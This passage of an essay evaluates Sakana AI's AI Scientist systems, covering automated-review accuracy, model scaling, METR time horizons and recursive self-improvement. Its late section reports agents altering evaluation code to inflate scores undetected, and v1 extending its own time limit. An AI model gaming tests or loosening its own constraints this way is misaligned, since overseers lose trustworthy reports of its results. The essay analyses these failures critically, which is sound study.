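| Bad papers rejected | 33 | 56 |

A paper the Automated Reviewer accepts has a 43 percent chance of being good, compared with 57 percent for one that human reviewers accept and 32 percent for one picked at random. Its rejections are more informative, because only 5 of the 38 papers it rejects are good. So it should work fairly well for discarding weak drafts, but its acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good.

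The human figures come from a 2021 experiment with two committees at a different conference, NeurIPS, and count a disagreement between the committees as a human "error". The two conferences also had different papers and acceptance rates. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not exact" and say that no better data exist.

The mismatch matters most for another of their measures, the F1 score, which combines the share of good papers a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are good. F1 tends to rise with the proportion of good papers in the pool. The Automated Reviewer scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers and humans scored 0.49, but random decisions on the 2025 papers scored 0.48. Applying both sets of error rates to the 100 papers above shrinks the gap to 0.57 for the Automated Reviewer against 0.52 for humans.

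The reviewer's strictness also seems to depend on the model behind it. Beel and colleagues tried the older GPT-4o version on ten human-written papers, five of which had been accepted. It rejected nine and accepted one that human reviewers had rejected. Ten papers are too few for a reliable error rate, but in the newer test the reviewer was lenient instead.

Finally, Lu and colleagues validated the reviewer on papers written by people. A tidy manuscript is some evidence of careful work when a person wrote it, but a language model can write one about an experiment that went wrong. The older reviewer rejected all seven of v1's papers on recommender systems, often for sensible reasons such as the single small dataset, but it missed the flawed results. The newer reviewer also reads only the manuscript, which Luo and colleagues' test suggests isn't enough to detect the most serious errors.

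### Comparing systems by their scores

Using several reviewers reduces dependence on any one of them. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 15 research proposals to v1, v2 and two other systems, CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper. The proposals came from a fifth system, FARS, which had already written its own papers on them. Three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored every paper from 1 to 5.

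| Average score | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 2.14 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| CycleResearcher | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Data-to-Paper | 1.87 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| v1 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| v2 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FARS did best with all three reviewers, and their comments suggest this was because it developed ideas further. On a proposal about judging web agents, its paper described a procedure that someone could follow and reported results, while the papers from v1 and v2 never turned the idea into a working method.

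There is too little evidence to conclude that v2 is worse than v1. Gemini and Claude gave every paper from both systems the lowest possible score, so their scores can't separate the two. GPT-5.4 scored v1 higher, but only by a total of three points over 15 papers. Gemini's and Claude's rankings had a correlation of 0.91, mostly because both scored FARS higher and gave nearly every other paper a 1. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with theirs at only about 0.32.

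The comparison was also uneven. v1 and v2 ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. Each wrote three papers per proposal, and a language model merged them into one, so the reviewers never saw a paper as either system had written it. FARS worked on its own proposals and had access to 160 graphics processors. In 虎嗅网's essay on automated science, *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026), Zheng Zhang of the University of Hong Kong puts the cost of a FARS paper at more than $1,000. Papers from v1 and v2 cost $16 and $26 in this comparison.

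Zhang also reports that another AI reviewer, built at Stanford, gave the first 100 FARS papers an average of 5.05 on ICLR's scale, while human submissions to ICLR 2026 averaged 4.21. Ravideshik and Kejriwal's reviewers gave FARS's papers less than half marks, but they scored no human papers, so we don't know how a typical human submission would have done. Scores like these can reveal a large gap between systems judged by the same reviewers under the same conditions, but they can't show how a system compares with people unless human papers go through the same process.

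## What does it imply for automating AI research itself?

The AI Scientist does research on machine learning, so its discoveries could in principle improve the kind of model that runs it. The idea that AI could make itself better in this way, over and over, goes by the name of recursive self-improvement. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Agents can carry out every stage of AI research.
2. Their research gets better with better models and more computing power.
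3. Models will keep improving, and computing power will keep growing.
4. The research helps to build better models, which then do better research.

Shengran Hu, who co-wrote the Nature paper, told UBC that The AI Scientist could use its discoveries "to become better at making further discoveries". In June 2026 Sakana AI set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab to pursue this. It plans to use language models built for agents to power an AI Scientist, which would then build better models of the same kind. The company hopes to do this with modest computing power, since Japan can't match the largest American and Chinese data centres.

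Sakana AI has not closed this loop yet. The Agentic Scientist runs on models from other companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so Sakana AI can't build its discoveries into them. At a symposium in October 2026, Sakana AI announced that it would train its own language models from scratch and that it hoped to release a small one in spring 2027.

Even the first premise needs a qualification. The Agentic Scientist can draft its own task from a short brief, but Lange and colleagues found this reliable only for simple problems such as packing circles. On larger problems it may fail to produce a working starting program and evaluation, so people prepared the five tasks in its main evaluation by hand.

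### Do better models and more computing produce better papers?

For the Nature paper, Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025 and had the Automated Reviewer score the resulting papers. Newer models got higher scores, and release date accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). Papers from the latest models scored close to borderline for acceptance at a workshop. But the fit pools results from v1 and v2 of the system, so some of the rise may come from the newer system rather than the newer models.

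More computing also helped. Letting v2 run 30 experiments in its tree search instead of 5 raised its average score, but the averages all lie between roughly 3.2 and 4.0 out of 10, so the gain was less than a point and the papers were still poor. Some of the gain could come from selection, because a larger search offers more chances of a lucky result, and Luo and colleagues showed that v2 tends to pick the luckiest one if it can see the test scores.

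Both experiments used the makers' own automated reviewer to evaluate the results. That reviewer accepts about half of the papers it should reject, and it may also give higher scores to the smoother writing of newer models. A measure that doesn't depend on the reviewer would be better evidence.

Lange and colleagues tested 14 combinations of a language model and a harness, the program that gives a model its tools, on five machine-learning tasks. Each of the 70 runs produced a paper for the Automated Reviewer and a program with a measured score. Newer models again tended to get higher review scores, more clearly among Anthropic's models than OpenAI's. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness.

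Lange and colleagues also found that the review scores agreed to some extent with measured performance. After they ranked the runs within each task, the correlation was 0.44, so one accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The correlation was strongest for tuning the settings of other programs and nearly absent for learned optimisation, in which one neural network trains another. This is some evidence that the reviewer responds to more than style. But it reads the results in each paper, so it may simply give higher scores to papers that report larger numbers, even if the tests behind those numbers are poor.

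### How fast are the models improving?

The Nature paper predicts that many of the system's coding problems will disappear soon, because the length of task that AI can complete was doubling every seven months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made that estimate in March 2025, and it now understates the pace. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.

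*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, adding open-ended tasks and others that take people far longer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the time horizon had been doubling about every four months, and that the update found some abilities still growing exponentially. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. According to a May 2026 note in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the older tasks.

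The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any eight hours of a researcher's work. METR says the tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the project, who would often be slower than someone who knew the code.

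The horizons seem to be much shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated by combining METR's chart with other benchmark scores. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

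The important question for The AI Scientist is whether models are getting better at the parts of research that no program can score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which requires a sense of what is worth measuring. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful but still saw progress. They rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

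Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He added that a fuller understanding will take much more work. One likely reason models do better at coding is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when a program can check for success. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was the right choice. If the gap persists, The AI Scientist will improve much faster at running experiments than at choosing them.

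### What has the Agentic Scientist contributed to AI?

Lange and colleagues gave the Agentic Scientist several problems in AI research. Three of them show quite different kinds of progress.

The system had to improve a program that fine-tunes a small language model to solve mathematics problems. The starting program used a common reinforcement learning method, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training reinforces those that do better than the rest. While it worked, the system had access to the model's accuracy on one set of problems, but not on the final test set. After 50 rounds, the best program raised test accuracy from 47.8 to 68.0 percent.

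This is a large gain, but most of the ideas were not new. The system found published techniques, rewrote them and worked out which combinations helped. One technique lets training boost unlikely but promising words more strongly. Another changes how training weighs answers of different lengths. Lange and colleagues say these were not independent rediscoveries, because the system could search the web and its model had probably seen the papers in training. Some of the settings the system chose were fragile, and training occasionally broke down when the researchers reran the program.

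An evolution strategy searches for a good solution by trying many random variations, keeping the better ones and adjusting how it generates the next batch. CMA-ES is a standard method of this kind. The Agentic Scientist designed an optimiser by adding three tiny neural networks, with 364 parameters in total, to a simpler relative of CMA-ES. The networks can strengthen or weaken the method's usual adjustments by up to a factor of two, and they leave those adjustments unchanged when they output zero.

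It trained these networks on artificial problems and chose among designs by how well they taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Researchers then tested the winning design on seven other control tasks that the search had not used. It matched or beat the average result of CMA-ES on five and did worse on two. Sakana AI has added the optimiser to a public software library.

The design shows signs of being fitted to the walking robot. One of its mechanisms widens the search again late in a run, but it can't switch on during the 50 rounds of training on artificial problems, so only the 2,000-round robot test could have rewarded it. Still, the results on unseen tasks show that much of the benefit carried over.

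In a method called Doc-to-LoRA, one network reads a document and writes a small add-on for a language model, which can then answer questions about the document without the text in its prompt. For a long document, the network writes one add-on per section and merges them. When the document contains several similar facts, the model with the merged add-on mixes them up.

The Agentic Scientist redesigned the network, added training goals and tried other ways of merging, but accuracy never exceeded 51.7 percent. It then weighted each add-on according to the question, which raised accuracy to 90.8 percent. Trimming irrelevant text and never splitting a fact in two raised it to 98.0 percent. Its paper concluded that the network had been storing the facts well enough and that the problem was choosing the right add-on for each question.

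This comes closest to a discovery, because the system explained a failure and supported the explanation with ablations. But search engines already choose text by its relevance to a question, and doing so makes the task easier than it was for the original method, which merged its add-ons without seeing the question. The test was also artificial, with up to four numbers hidden in filler text. Lange and colleagues have not shown that the method works on real documents.

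So the fine-tuning result is mostly hill-climbing, and the other two mix it with some insight. How much this matters depends on the goal. A scientist wants to know why a method works and whether anyone has tried it before. A company that wants a better model gains just as much from a clever combination of old techniques as from a new one, so hill-climbing could drive self-improvement for a while. It would slow as the supply of unused techniques ran out, unless people or machines kept adding new ones.

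### Would the loop speed up?

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, a much larger company than Sakana. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (as reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research.

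Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding is also weak evidence about systems that work alone. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, which implies that people still led it in 2026. That arrangement is closer to the co-scientist setting than to an unattended pipeline.

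Fast progress in AI research now doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes automating AI research from an "intelligence explosion", in which progress continues to accelerate after automation. An explosion requires better models to supply much more research labour, that labour to produce much more research, and the research to produce better models. The second step could fail because experiments need computing power, which extra labour doesn't provide. Davidson thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest form of this objection, but that a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later.

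The Agentic Scientist gives a small example of diminishing returns. On the fine-tuning task, two parallel workers reached a single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four workers did no better than two. Lange and colleagues suggest that workers in larger groups pursue similar small improvements. When they stopped two workers from sharing their conclusions, the pair progressed more slowly, but the difference in best final score was not statistically significant.

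Clune expects communities of AI scientists to bring about "the next major scientific revolution". In this test, sharing made the agents faster but didn't clearly improve their final results. The test covered one narrow task with only three runs per setting, so it is weak evidence about a community that works on many questions for years.

### When the program changes its own test

The fine-tuning task also exposed a problem with checking results. In two of the three runs that combined the Pi harness with the model Kimi K3, the agent wrote programs that changed how the evaluation worked. The original test gave the fine-tuned model one attempt at each problem, but some of the programs had it answer several times and submit the most common answer, which raises the score without improving the training.

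The instructions were to find a better training method, but neither they nor the rubrics prohibited changing the evaluation. The altered programs passed both the evaluation program and the rubrics. Researchers found them only by auditing the code by hand, and found more in the experiment on shared knowledge. Pi still did well after they excluded these programs, so the agent had not needed the shortcut.

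v1 did something similar in 2024, when it edited its code to extend its own time limit. Researchers can forbid each trick once they know about it, but a rubric only covers what its author thought of. Stricter instructions have a cost as well. OpenAI's coding agent read the same task so literally that it never adjusted any settings after changing the algorithm, and made less progress as a result. Sakana AI now describes agents that find shortcuts around their constraints as part of "the central engineering problem" of self-improvement.

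The problem would be worse in a closed loop. A false result in a paper may mislead a few readers, but a self-improving system would build it into the model that does the next round of research. If the altered test also decided which model to keep, the loop could favour models that are good at altering tests.

In mathematics, unlike in AI research, a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but after that they don't need to trust the system that wrote the proof.

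Machine learning has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. A program can confirm that code ran and that a table matches the logs, but it can't establish that a comparison was fair, that the test measured the right thing or that the result will hold in other settings. The audit agent in the Agentic Scientist compares the paper with the recorded evidence, so it can approve an accurate account of a bad experiment.

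### Cheap papers and expensive checks

For now, people do most of this checking, and their time doesn't get cheaper as models improve. At Clune's estimate of about $140 per paper, a thousand papers from v2 would cost about $140,000. If three reviewers each spent three hours on every paper, reviewing them all would take 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Ordinary review would also miss errors that show up only in the code and logs.

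The risks that Lu and colleagues list for their work include an overloaded review system, inflated publication records and the reuse of other people's ideas without credit. Apart from the ALIFE paper, Lange and colleagues kept the Agentic Scientist's papers for internal evaluation. They recommend that people disclose what agents contributed and watermark generated papers. Disclosure and watermarks would help editors decide how to handle such papers, but somebody would still have to check the papers themselves. The code for all three versions is public, so other users may be less restrained about releasing what they generate.

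Automated reviewers are the obvious way to cut the cost, but Lange and colleagues warn that systems can learn to game them, as they can any other score. They prefer to test each result on new tasks that researchers choose before the search begins and hide from the agents. They came close to this when they tested the optimiser on seven unseen control tasks, though they chose the tasks after the search. Such tests mostly need computing time, so they could keep up with a large number of papers. They would catch many results that work only on the original benchmark, but they can't show whether an idea is new or the question was worth asking.
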